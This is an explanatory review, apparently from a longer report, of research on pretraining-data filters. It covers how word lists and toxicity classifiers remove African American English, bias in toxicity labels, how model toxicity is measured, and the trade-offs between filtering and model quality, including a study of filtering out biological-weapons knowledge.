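Even the pages with AAE features often weren't ordinary writing by AAE speakers. The readers judged 51% of those in C4 unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-made, and others came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the marked pages in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric, compared with nearly 15% when the pages the list removed were included. These figures imply that roughly a fifth of the removed pages overlapped with lyrics.

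These errors make it hard to say how much real AAE the list removed, but they don't necessarily make the 42% too high. Suppose that the list removes a share r of the marked pages, and that real AAE appears on a share a of the removed pages and a share k of the kept ones. The list's removal rate for real AAE is then

ra / (ra + (1 − r)k).

If the marked pages that the word list removed were as likely to be real African American English (AAE) as the marked pages it kept, the list removed 37% of the real AAE, no matter how many marked pages are mistakes. In the sample, readers found AAE more often on removed pages than on kept ones, which raises the rate. If 60% of the removed pages and 40% of the kept pages were real AAE, for example, the list would have removed 47% of the real AAE. Part of the difference may be circular, though, because the reclaimed slur on the word list may also have helped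 readers recognise a page as AAE.

The formula also leaves out AAE that the classifier did not label as such. The classifier might label a church newsletter with AAE grammar but little slang as White-aligned, and the list would be less likely to remove it. The removal rate for all AAE could therefore be well below 37%.

Two teams have found that the list removes pages with vocabulary typical of AAE about six times as often as pages with White-aligned vocabulary, which supports part of the original claim. Deas and colleagues also used a separate program to look for 17 grammatical features, and all of them became less frequent after filtering. Nobody knows what share of the AAE on the web the list deleted, so the claim that it deleted 42% is too strong. The figure for Hispanic-aligned English is even less reliable because it comes from the same classifier and speakers did not check it in a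 comparable way.

### How little AAE there is to filter

Deas and colleagues counted the documents that a classifier marked as African American English (AAE) in 12 open corpora. These documents made up 0.007% of RedPajama and 0.18% of its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. If the classifier is as unreliable on these corpora as on C4, the true shares may be less than half as large.

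The word list causes only part of the scarcity of AAE in C4. Without the list, pages marked as AAE would make up 0.11% of C4 instead of 0.07%. Most of the scarcity comes from the sources, because everyday AAE is mainly spoken and transcripts of it are rare online.

The team tested 16 newer filters on pages from RedPajama-v2 to see whether they have the same bias as word lists. The filters included language detectors, Dolma's toxicity classifier, quality classifiers and language models that rate pages. Thirteen gave pages marked as AAE lower average scores than pages marked as White-aligned, so these filters are more likely to remove AAE.

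This result is weaker than it looks because it covers only pages with a dialect probability of at least 80%, and readers found AAE in less than a third of the C4 pages that scored this high. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters were mostly scoring lists of artists and search terms, which a quality filter ought to reject. In another test, on AAE from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations higher than tweets or lyrics. But this test included no matching White-aligned text, so it can't show whether a filter scores one dialect higher than the other.

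The readers also judged whether the AAE that remained in C4 was suitable for a language model to produce. They considered 28.9% of it inappropriate and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher before filtering with the word list, so the list removed some text that AAE speakers might also want removed.

But the readers hardly agreed about which texts these were. Kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and slightly below zero for stereotypes, which is no better than chance. It was 0.75 for whether a text contained AAE at all. The 28.9% therefore reflects three people's separate opinions and is a poor guide to what AAE speakers in general would accept.

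### Labels from people who don't speak AAE

Much of the bias in toxicity classifiers comes from their training labels. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. In both, the more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely labellers were to call it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.36.

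Part of this comes from how researchers chose the tweets. They built the smaller set by searching for terms from Hatebase, and labellers called 83% of the resulting tweets offensive or hateful. Such a set contains few harmless uses of AAE for a classifier to learn from.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set wrongly classified 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of White-aligned ones. These errors may include tweets that labellers had called hateful, because the study counts false positives separately for each category. On the larger set, the false positive rates for abuse were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for White-aligned ones.

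These comparisons again use the dialect classifier, which works better on tweets than on web pages because it was trained on tweets. The researchers also had 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White authors. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as expected, because many African Americans don't write in AAE, but measuring it doesn't require inferring anyone's dialect.

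To find out whether labellers would change their minds if they knew more about the speaker, the team had 1,351 tweets labelled under three conditions, with five workers per tweet and different workers in each condition. Some workers were told nothing about the author, some saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. The results for AAE tweets were:

| What the workers knew | Tweets called offensive to someone | Tweets called offensive to the worker |
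|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When the dialect was mentioned, the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell by more than a fifth, even though the text was the same. Mentioning the dialect did not significantly change how often the workers themselves took offence.

This is good evidence that missing context affects labels, but it doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from AAE speakers would have been a better standard.

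The pattern extends beyond two datasets. Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five and compared how often each one labeled tweets with categories such as "hate", "sexism" and "harassment". In 9 of 11 comparisons, the classifier assigned the negative category significantly more often to tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE. One classifier labeled 17.3% of their tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by people who mostly wrote in White-aligned English. When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur, the gaps usually shrank and in some cases reversed. Individual words therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the bias.

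In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found a similar gap in toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard American English, and more AAE tweets exceeded the threshold at almost every setting. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores must account for most of the difference. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, so some of the high scores could be correct.

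### National varieties of English

Developers rarely publish tests of their filters for dialect bias, but *Dolma* (2024) reports one. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the Dolma corpus, collected comments from Reddit forums about particular places, using countries with more than 50,000 comments. It then compared the share of comments that its toxicity classifier flagged for each country. At every threshold, the shares for any two countries differed by less than 5%, which the researchers took to mean that there was little or no bias.

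The test can't show whether the classifier is biased against AAE. People who write in AAE are a minority on any forum about the United States, so even a severe bias against them would hardly change a national average. The researchers call the forums a "crude proxy" for dialect. A gap of less than five percentage points can also be large in relative terms. A classifier that flagged 2% of comments from one country and 6% from another would pass, though it flagged comments from the second country three times as often. Dolma's toxicity classifier was later among the 13 filters found to give lower scores to pages marked as AAE.

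The institute's language filter did better. The team tested it on spoken and written documents from nine countries in the International Corpus of English. At Dolma's threshold of 0.5, the filter recognised every document as English. At 0.9 it recognised only most of them, so a strict threshold can remove text in some national varieties. C4 used a different detector with a threshold of 0.99, which may have removed more of this text.

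Reclaimed words cause similar problems in other communities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites work in which harm detectors misclassified slurs that queer speakers use for themselves and performed worst on text by the people they were meant to protect.

### What happens to the models

A model that has seen less AAE should be worse at predicting it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tried several ways to make the model less toxic. The method closest to filtering trained it further on comments that labellers had marked as harmless, while others steered it away from toxic words as it wrote. The team then measured perplexity on harmless tweets that existed in both AAE and White-aligned versions with the same content.

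Perplexity rose on both sets after adaptation and after steering, but disproportionately on AAE. Before any correction, it was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, and with the strongest steering it was almost 400 times as high. No developer would use a model damaged that badly, so the 400 is more useful as a warning about very strong steering than as an estimate of what filtering does. In the same study, one steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions (not the AAE set).

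Xu and colleagues also had the models continue 50 prompts in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with those of the original GPT-2. Every corrected model was more likely to drift off topic when the prompt was in AAE. Adaptation was the only method that did not make the writing less fluent overall. The researchers point out elsewhere in the paper that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE, which could have affected these ratings.

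*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* provides more direct evidence about pretraining filters, because DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. The model trained on all of C4 had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones (perplexities of about 250 and 120). Filtering increased both losses, but it increased the loss on AAE more. These results probably understate the total effect of filtering, since the C4 word list had already removed many pages with AAE vocabulary.

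The same study found that automatic scores can exaggerate how toxic a model is when it continues AAE. When the model with the strictest filter continued tweets, at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic for 22% of AAE tweets and 14% of White-aligned ones. Human raters read 100 continuations for each dialect and saw no clear difference in toxicity. Perspective's bias against AAE can therefore inflate a model's toxicity score, and a developer who responds by filtering more strictly may remove still more AAE.

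Newer studies confirm that models still handle AAE poorly, but they test finished models and can't isolate the effect of pretraining filters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models associated AAE with negative traits even when they described African Americans positively. This gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. The paper also cites a study that found reward models, which score answers during preference training, to be about 4% less accurate on AAE. This is a problem for developers who hope to repair a filter's damage in post-training, because the reward model may push a chatbot away from the dialect.

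*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in AAE produced stereotyped stories about Black people's upbringing, though in a very positive tone. The researchers think training data is the likely cause. That would fit Deas and colleagues' finding that much of the supposed AAE in C4 consists of lyrics and advertisements.

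At least one recent system rarely blocked AAE. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers had a language model translate 17,495 AAE sentences into Standard American English. Its safety filter blocked only ten, mostly because they contained violent insults or sexual references to minors. This result covers only one system and one task.

### Raising the threshold for AAE

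The simplest remedy is to require a higher toxicity score before removing a page in African American English (AAE). If a filter wrongly removes 12% of harmless AAE pages and 3% of other harmless pages, the developer could raise the threshold for AAE until both rates were 3%. Ghimire argues that no single threshold can be fair, since AAE tweets were more likely to exceed almost any threshold. Separate thresholds could avoid this problem, but the filter would have to identify which pages are in AAE.

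The dialect classifier isn't accurate enough to choose which pages to exempt from C4's word list, and a lenient threshold would exempt many lists of artists and search terms. But exempting every page marked as African American English (AAE) would have kept only about 166,000 more pages, less than 0.05% of the corpus. Most of those pages might contain no AAE, but so few could hardly do a model much harm. Some would be abusive, so the developer might still want to screen them with a toxicity classifier.

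A higher threshold also lets through more abuse written in African American English, some of which may target other African Americans. Speakers of the dialect should arguably have a say in how much of that risk to accept.

### Reviewers who speak the dialect

AAE speakers could label the training examples, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) recommends. Deas and colleagues paid their readers $22.50 an hour, so a few thousand labels would cost much less than training a large model. The low agreement on what was appropriate is a reason to recruit more than three people.

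Telling existing labellers the likely dialect is cheaper, and it changed a substantial share of their answers. But it relies on them knowing how AAE speakers use the words in question. Labellers who don't know this may assume that every insult in a tweet is harmless once they are told the tweet is in AAE.

### Correcting the classifier

Zhou and colleagues tested whether technical fixes could remove the bias without new human labels. They used about 86,000 tweets from the larger set that Sap and colleagues had examined. In one method, they trained the classifier alongside a simple model given only each tweet's dialect. The simple model captured what dialect alone could predict, which pushed the main classifier toward other evidence. In another, they trained only on the hardest third of the tweets to classify, because a classifier can often get easy examples right with shortcuts such as "slang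 means toxic".

One study tried changing the toxicity labels on tweets in African American English (AAE). GPT-3 rewrote the tweets in White-aligned English, and if a classifier considered the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

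| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by White authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from the survey in which people stated their own race. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on AAE but did not narrow the gap between the two groups. African American authors' tweets were 1.74 times as likely to be flagged with the original labels and 1.84 times as likely with this method. Changing the labels gave the best result, but the ratio was still 1.53, which is a large gap.

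These results support fixing the labels before fixing the classifier. But the test tweets in the first column have the same kind of biased labels as the training tweets, so a better classifier could score worse on them. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using GPT-3's translations in a real system, because the model was probably trained on little AAE. They recommend having people write the translations instead.

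### Adding dialect text

AAE is scarce even before filtering, so a developer could add more of it, but finding enough is difficult. The transcribed conversations that Deas and colleagues used in their filter tests amounted to 11,787 documents averaging about 60 tokens each, or roughly 700,000 tokens in total, compared with 156 billion in C4.

*DiaLLM* (2026) adapted models to 18 national and regional varieties of English. Getting access to some of the texts required contacting the teams that held them. After cleaning, the collection had about 20 million tokens, including 1.3 million from Nigeria and 1.6 million from India. Collections this small may be more useful for adaptation than for pretraining, where they would make up a tiny fraction of the corpus unless the developer repeated them many times.

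Tweets and lyrics are easier to find, but they give a narrow picture of how people speak. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting African American English without speakers' consent could expose private information or teach models to caricature the dialect.

Some speakers may not want a chatbot to use AAE at all. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White mainstream English. This is a good reason not to have chatbots imitate AAE by default, but it doesn't justify removing AAE from training data. A chatbot that answers in standard English may still need to understand questions written in AAE. If it can't, speakers have to change how they write to use it, as Xu and colleagues point out.

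Masking AAE conversations, so that the model processes the text but isn't trained to predict it, might help the model learn to understand the dialect without learning to write it. But Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested masking on toxic comments, and it might not work as well for a dialect. Masking would also make the model worse at writing AAE for people who ask for it, such as a novelist working on dialogue. A developer could instead train on the dialect normally and use post-training to teach the chatbot to answer in standard English unless the user asks for something else.

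## What filtering does to a model's toxicity and quality

Developers accept that a filter will delete some harmless pages because they expect it to make the model less toxic. It does, but the measured reduction depends on who or what rates the toxicity, and strict filters also make models worse at other things.

### How researchers measure a model's toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced the standard test in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every continuation from 0 to 1.

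Researchers usually report two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If each continuation has a chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

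1 − (1 − q)²⁵.

GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts were equally risky, only about 2.6% of its continuations would be toxic, and halving that rate would lower the toxicity probability to 28%. On toxic prompts, under the same assumption, halving the rate would lower the toxicity probability from 88% to 65%, a smaller proportional drop.

Perspective is also less reliable on a model's writing than on people's. Three of the researchers agreed with its labels 88% of the time on 100 web documents and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2.

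Gehman and colleagues used the test to compare ways of correcting GPT-2. For adaptation, they trained it further on about 150,000 documents.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Adaptation on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| Adaptation on toxic text | 96% | 77% |
| Blocking the C4 word list's entries as the model writes | 81% | 43% |

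Adapting the model on non-toxic text halved the figure for non-toxic prompts. Blocking listed words barely helped, presumably because a model can produce abusive text without them. A steering method scored lower, at 49% and 17%, but it was so slow that the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

### When one classifier both filters and grades

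Like the labelling studies, filtering studies often use one classifier both to clean the data and to grade the model. The classifier's errors then affect both steps, which can make the filter look better than it is.

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter. They trained models on a billion tokens of web text. One filter removed texts containing listed words, and another removed texts that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify. They replaced the removed texts with clean ones so that every model had the same amount of training data. They graded the models' continuations with Detoxify, and again with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. The table gives the toxicity probability for a model with a billion parameters, with the relative change in brackets.

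| Method | Graded by Detoxify | Graded by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Word-list filter | 44.8% (−24%) | 45.5% (−19%) |
| Detoxify filter | 35.7% (−40%) | 41.0% (−27%) |
| Preference training (DPO) | 43.3% (−27%) | 40.6% (−28%) |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% (−89%) | 23.0% (−59%) |

The Detoxify filter clearly beat preference training when Detoxify did the grading, but the two did equally well when the second classifier did. Some of the change may have another cause, since a filter trained on open abuse could be worse at removing stereotypes. But the benefit of preference training did not shrink, so it seems likely that errors shared by the filter and its grader inflated the filter's first result.

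### Selecting text by its influence

IF-Guide, the team's own method, estimates how much each training text contributes to toxic output, regardless of how offensive the text looks. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more.

1. The researchers collect continuations that Detoxify rates as toxic and others that it rates as harmless.
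2. For each training token, they estimate how much learning it makes the toxic continuations more likely, and subtract the same estimate for the harmless ones. Without this subtraction, punctuation and words like "the" rank highly.
3. They select high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents where these are most concentrated, until they have 2% of the corpus.
4. They train a new model and penalise it for predicting the selected tokens.

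The quantity that training minimises is

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens).

Masking would drop the second sum. Here it stays with its sign reversed, so the model learns to avoid the selected tokens.

Influence scores did not work well as a filter in an earlier test, which scored whole documents and deleted the most influential ones. Deleting up to 10% of the corpus lowered toxicity by at most 10%, while deleting half lowered it by a third and raised perplexity by 21%. IF-Guide's success therefore depends on scoring tokens separately and penalising them. The comparison can't show that influence would beat a classifier if both were used to delete the same amount of text.

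The penalty also raised the billion-parameter model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, whereas neither filter raised it. Applying IF-Guide to already trained models reduced toxicity about as much but raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

Scoring a billion tokens with a small model took 7.5 hours on one H100 chip. At $2 an hour, scoring a trillion would cost about $15,000.

### Human judgements of filtered models

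*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. DeepMind's researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, with and without Perspective filtering, and tested them on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
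| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 31% | 5% |

The output filter in the last row does not change the training data. A separate classifier scores up to four continuations, and the filter returns the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies. The output filter did better than a training filter that discarded 78% of the corpus, and combining the two lowered the figures to 8% and 1%. However, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the output filter.

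The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the models really were less toxic. But the scores became less reliable as toxicity fell. After the strongest treatments, when Perspective scored a continuation above 0.75, people usually considered it harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

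The lower base rate of toxic text explains part of this. Suppose a grader catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's continuations are toxic, about 81% of the flags are correct. If filtering lowers the toxic share to 0.5%, only about 29% of the flags are correct. The flagged share falls from about 5% to 1.4%, a factor of about 3.5, while the toxic share falls tenfold.

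In this example the automatic score understates the improvement, but using the same classifier to filter the data and score the model tends to overstate it. Nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger. A developer who keeps filtering until the score reaches zero may end up removing little except harmless mentions of gay people.

### What happens as a filter gets stricter

The most detailed comparison of thresholds is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. To test toxicity filters, they took a version of C4 built without its word-list filter and removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, trying five different thresholds. They also tested the word list alone, and an "inverse" filter that removed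 the least toxic text, which scored below 0.06.

They measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To test toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model to label offensive text. To test question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on about 30. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all the data.

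| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4 word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not given |

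Stricter filters made models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. Removing only the highest-scoring 2% of the data did not reduce toxic generation. The word list reduced toxic generation about as much as the classifier at a 0.7 threshold, but removed one and a half times as much data.

The 5.2% fall in identification at the strictest threshold comes mostly from difficult examples. Scores fell by less than two points on two ordinary test sets, but from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the third and fourth rounds of the adversarial dataset by Vidgen and colleagues. People wrote those examples to fool a classifier, and many are subtle. The filtered model could still recognise plain abuse but was worse at the harder cases, where a developer most needs a good model.

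The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They list two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, and on one identification test the two scores differ by 1.9 points, which is more than most of the filters changed the results. They also used Perspective both to filter text and to grade what the models generated. The halving of toxic generation at 0.3 is too large to dismiss for either reason, though its exact size is doubtful.

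The same toxicity threshold can remove very different amounts of text, so it helps to compare filters by how much they remove as well. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data at a threshold of 0.5, while DeepMind's researchers found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher. DeepMind's copy of C4 had already been filtered with the word list, and the teams may have measured these shares or scored long documents differently.

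Later work supports the main trade-off, but some of the ability lost in the 2023 study may have come from having less text. In experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues, models became worse at detecting offensive text when the team deleted toxic samples and better when it replaced them with harmless ones. The 2023 study also predates much current practice, and its models had no preference training. In the later 4chan experiments, preference training made a model trained on toxic text less toxic than one trained on clean text.

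### Why quality filters made models more toxic

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. The four thresholds they tested kept between 46% and 91% of C4. Average question-answering scores rose by 0.7% to 2.5%, and toxicity identification improved at three of the four thresholds, by up to 1.8%. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite result for identification, but this contradicts the numbers beneath it.) Toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%.

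In this corpus, documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and have higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose but also swearing and sex. Quality filters remove text such as advertisements, menus and garbled pages, which are mostly inoffensive.

A quality filter can increase the share of toxic text in a corpus. If 4% of a corpus is toxic, and the filter removes 27% of the text, of which only 2% is toxic, then toxic text makes up 4.7% of what remains. Training on the better prose that remains helps the model answer questions, but the larger share of toxic text also makes it more likely to produce such text.

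That explanation can't be complete, because removing the *highest*-quality text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. The increases may also be smaller, since the quality filters raised toxic generation by only about 3% to 6% when measured against the other set of scores for the unfiltered model.

Newer studies disagree about whether quality filters help, mainly because they test different things. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared models trained on 172 billion tokens, either filtered for quality or chosen at random, and the filtered text gave better results on eight tasks. This comparison favors filtering because it holds the amount of text fixed.

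In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the effect of filtering when a developer can train for as long as it likes on everything in the crawl. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl or on one of five filtered versions of it, repeating the text many times. The smallest models always did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter. The largest models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been randomly shuffled.

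The team estimates that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens could start to give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole crawl once, so quality filters should remain useful for some time. None of the five filters targeted toxicity, but the result suggests that a large developer loses more by deleting text than experiments on small models indicate.

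### Three causes of lost quality

A filtered model may perform worse simply because it was trained on less text. Researchers can test for this by removing the same amount of harmless text instead and checking whether performance falls equally. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this with a small model trained on about 100 million words. Removing every sentence that a classifier labelled toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total, lowered language scores slightly. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered them by the same amount, so in this case the loss seems to come from having less text.

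Researchers can instead refill the corpus to its original size, as Coalson and colleagues did. With refilling, neither of their filters raised perplexity.

The remaining text may also be less varied. When Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time from the Pile, a mixed corpus, the amount of data removed poorly predicted how much performance fell. Removing books, 7% of the data, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, while removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, lowered them by 0.1%.

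To isolate the effect of variety, a study would have to replace each deleted page with a harmless one of the same kind, such as a clean novel for an obscene one, and compare the result with refilling the corpus from whatever is left. None of the toxicity studies described here did this. Coalson and colleagues came closest to showing such an effect. Their Detoxify filter lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all four models, even though they had refilled the corpus and kept only inoffensive test passages. LAMBADA tests narrative prose, so the filter may have removed too much fiction and dialogue.

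DeepMind's researchers found that their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering the training data worsened predictions for both, but more for women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. These results fit the finding that filtered models predict African American English less well.

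A benchmark may contain offensive text, which a filtered model will predict badly. Splitting the test text by toxicity isolates this effect. DeepMind researchers measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, separately on C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 for toxicity and on those it scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Loss on harmless text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
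| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 |

Filtering at the 0.2 threshold raised perplexity by about 3% on harmless text and 72% on toxic text. A benchmark full of swearing would therefore make a moderate filter look much worse than it is. Toxic documents make up just 0.6% of C4, so even the strictest filter's 0.9 rise in loss on them adds about 0.005 to the average loss across the corpus. That agrees with the trigger-phrase study, in which dropping offensive test examples barely changed the filtered model's deficit.

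The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting harmless text. The model performed about as well overall as one less than a third its size trained on unfiltered text, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter removed 78% of the corpus, so less data and less variety probably both contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Human raters still saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the model's writing was.

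### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

A model trained on text that had passed the strictest of those filters still wrote something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts. Filters aimed at specialised knowledge seem to have more lasting effects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used harmless questions, such as ones about virology techniques, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of documents, and they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on general tests.

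The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training failed far sooner, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid them.

The researchers also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose training data Maini and colleagues had filtered for harmful text in general. These models, however, did not consistently resist further training better than models trained on unfiltered data.

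O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what a model needs to learn. A fact about a particular virus appears in relatively few documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily infer it from the rest of the corpus. Insults are made of common words and attitudes that appear in novels, news reports and arguments about football, so a model can learn to be rude from text that no reasonable filter would remove. Rudeness is also easier to restore after filtering, because abusive posts are free, while the biology dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to create.

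This also helps reconcile the findings of Li and colleagues, whose models were easier to correct after training on 4chan, with those of Rathi and Radford, whose models learned to refuse medical questions without having learned medicine. Medical questions are easier to recognise than polite contempt. A model that fails to refuse a medical question also still lacks medical knowledge, whereas a model that fails to avoid contempt already has the words to express it.

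The reasoning is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. The models they compared differed in size, training and tests, and nobody in these studies filtered one corpus for both kinds of text. Their filtered models could answer many of the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge removed by filtering can be cheap to restore. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and strict filtering worked better in larger models. But further training on the removed protein families restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest models. How long the effect of filtering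 lasts therefore depends partly on whether people can get the missing data.

Some offensive text also conveys knowledge that appears on few pages, such as the meaning of an obscure slur or the coded vocabulary of a small hate group. If the hypothesis is right, a filter could keep a model from learning the slur "plonder" without making it any less likely to write that Velmarans are unsuited to positions of trust. The model would then also fail to recognise the slur when a user typed it.

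## Whether biased text can be filtered out

Every filter described so far checks one page, sentence or word at a time. That can work for an insult, but some bias exists only in the proportions of different content across a corpus.

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 harmless sentences about nurses, such as "The nurse said she would be back in an hour", and that 900 of them use "she" and 100 use "he". Nobody who read any one of them would find a reason to delete it. A model trained on them learns the imbalance anyway. If it gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss is

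−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.9. The model's output can also exaggerate the imbalance, because a program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time.

A filter that judges each sentence alone can't correct an imbalance between groups of sentences. Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences in which a nurse is a woman and 100 in which a nurse is a man. If the 900 were identical, the filter would have to keep or delete them all, and deleting them would leave a corpus in which every nurse is a man. To delete 800 and keep 100, a program needs the totals for both groups.

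A filter can also make an imbalance worse. Suppose it removes 10% of sentences about women and 2% of sentences about men, perhaps because it reacts to sexual words. If 200 sentences about surgeons use "she" and 800 use "he", the filter leaves 180 and 784, so the share with "she" falls from 20% to 18.7%. For nurses, it lowers that share from 90% to 89.2%, which reduces the imbalance. In general, a filter that removes a share a of sentences about women and b of sentences about men multiplies the ratio of women to men by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The C4 word list slightly lowered women's share of mentions.

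### Corpus statistics and model answers

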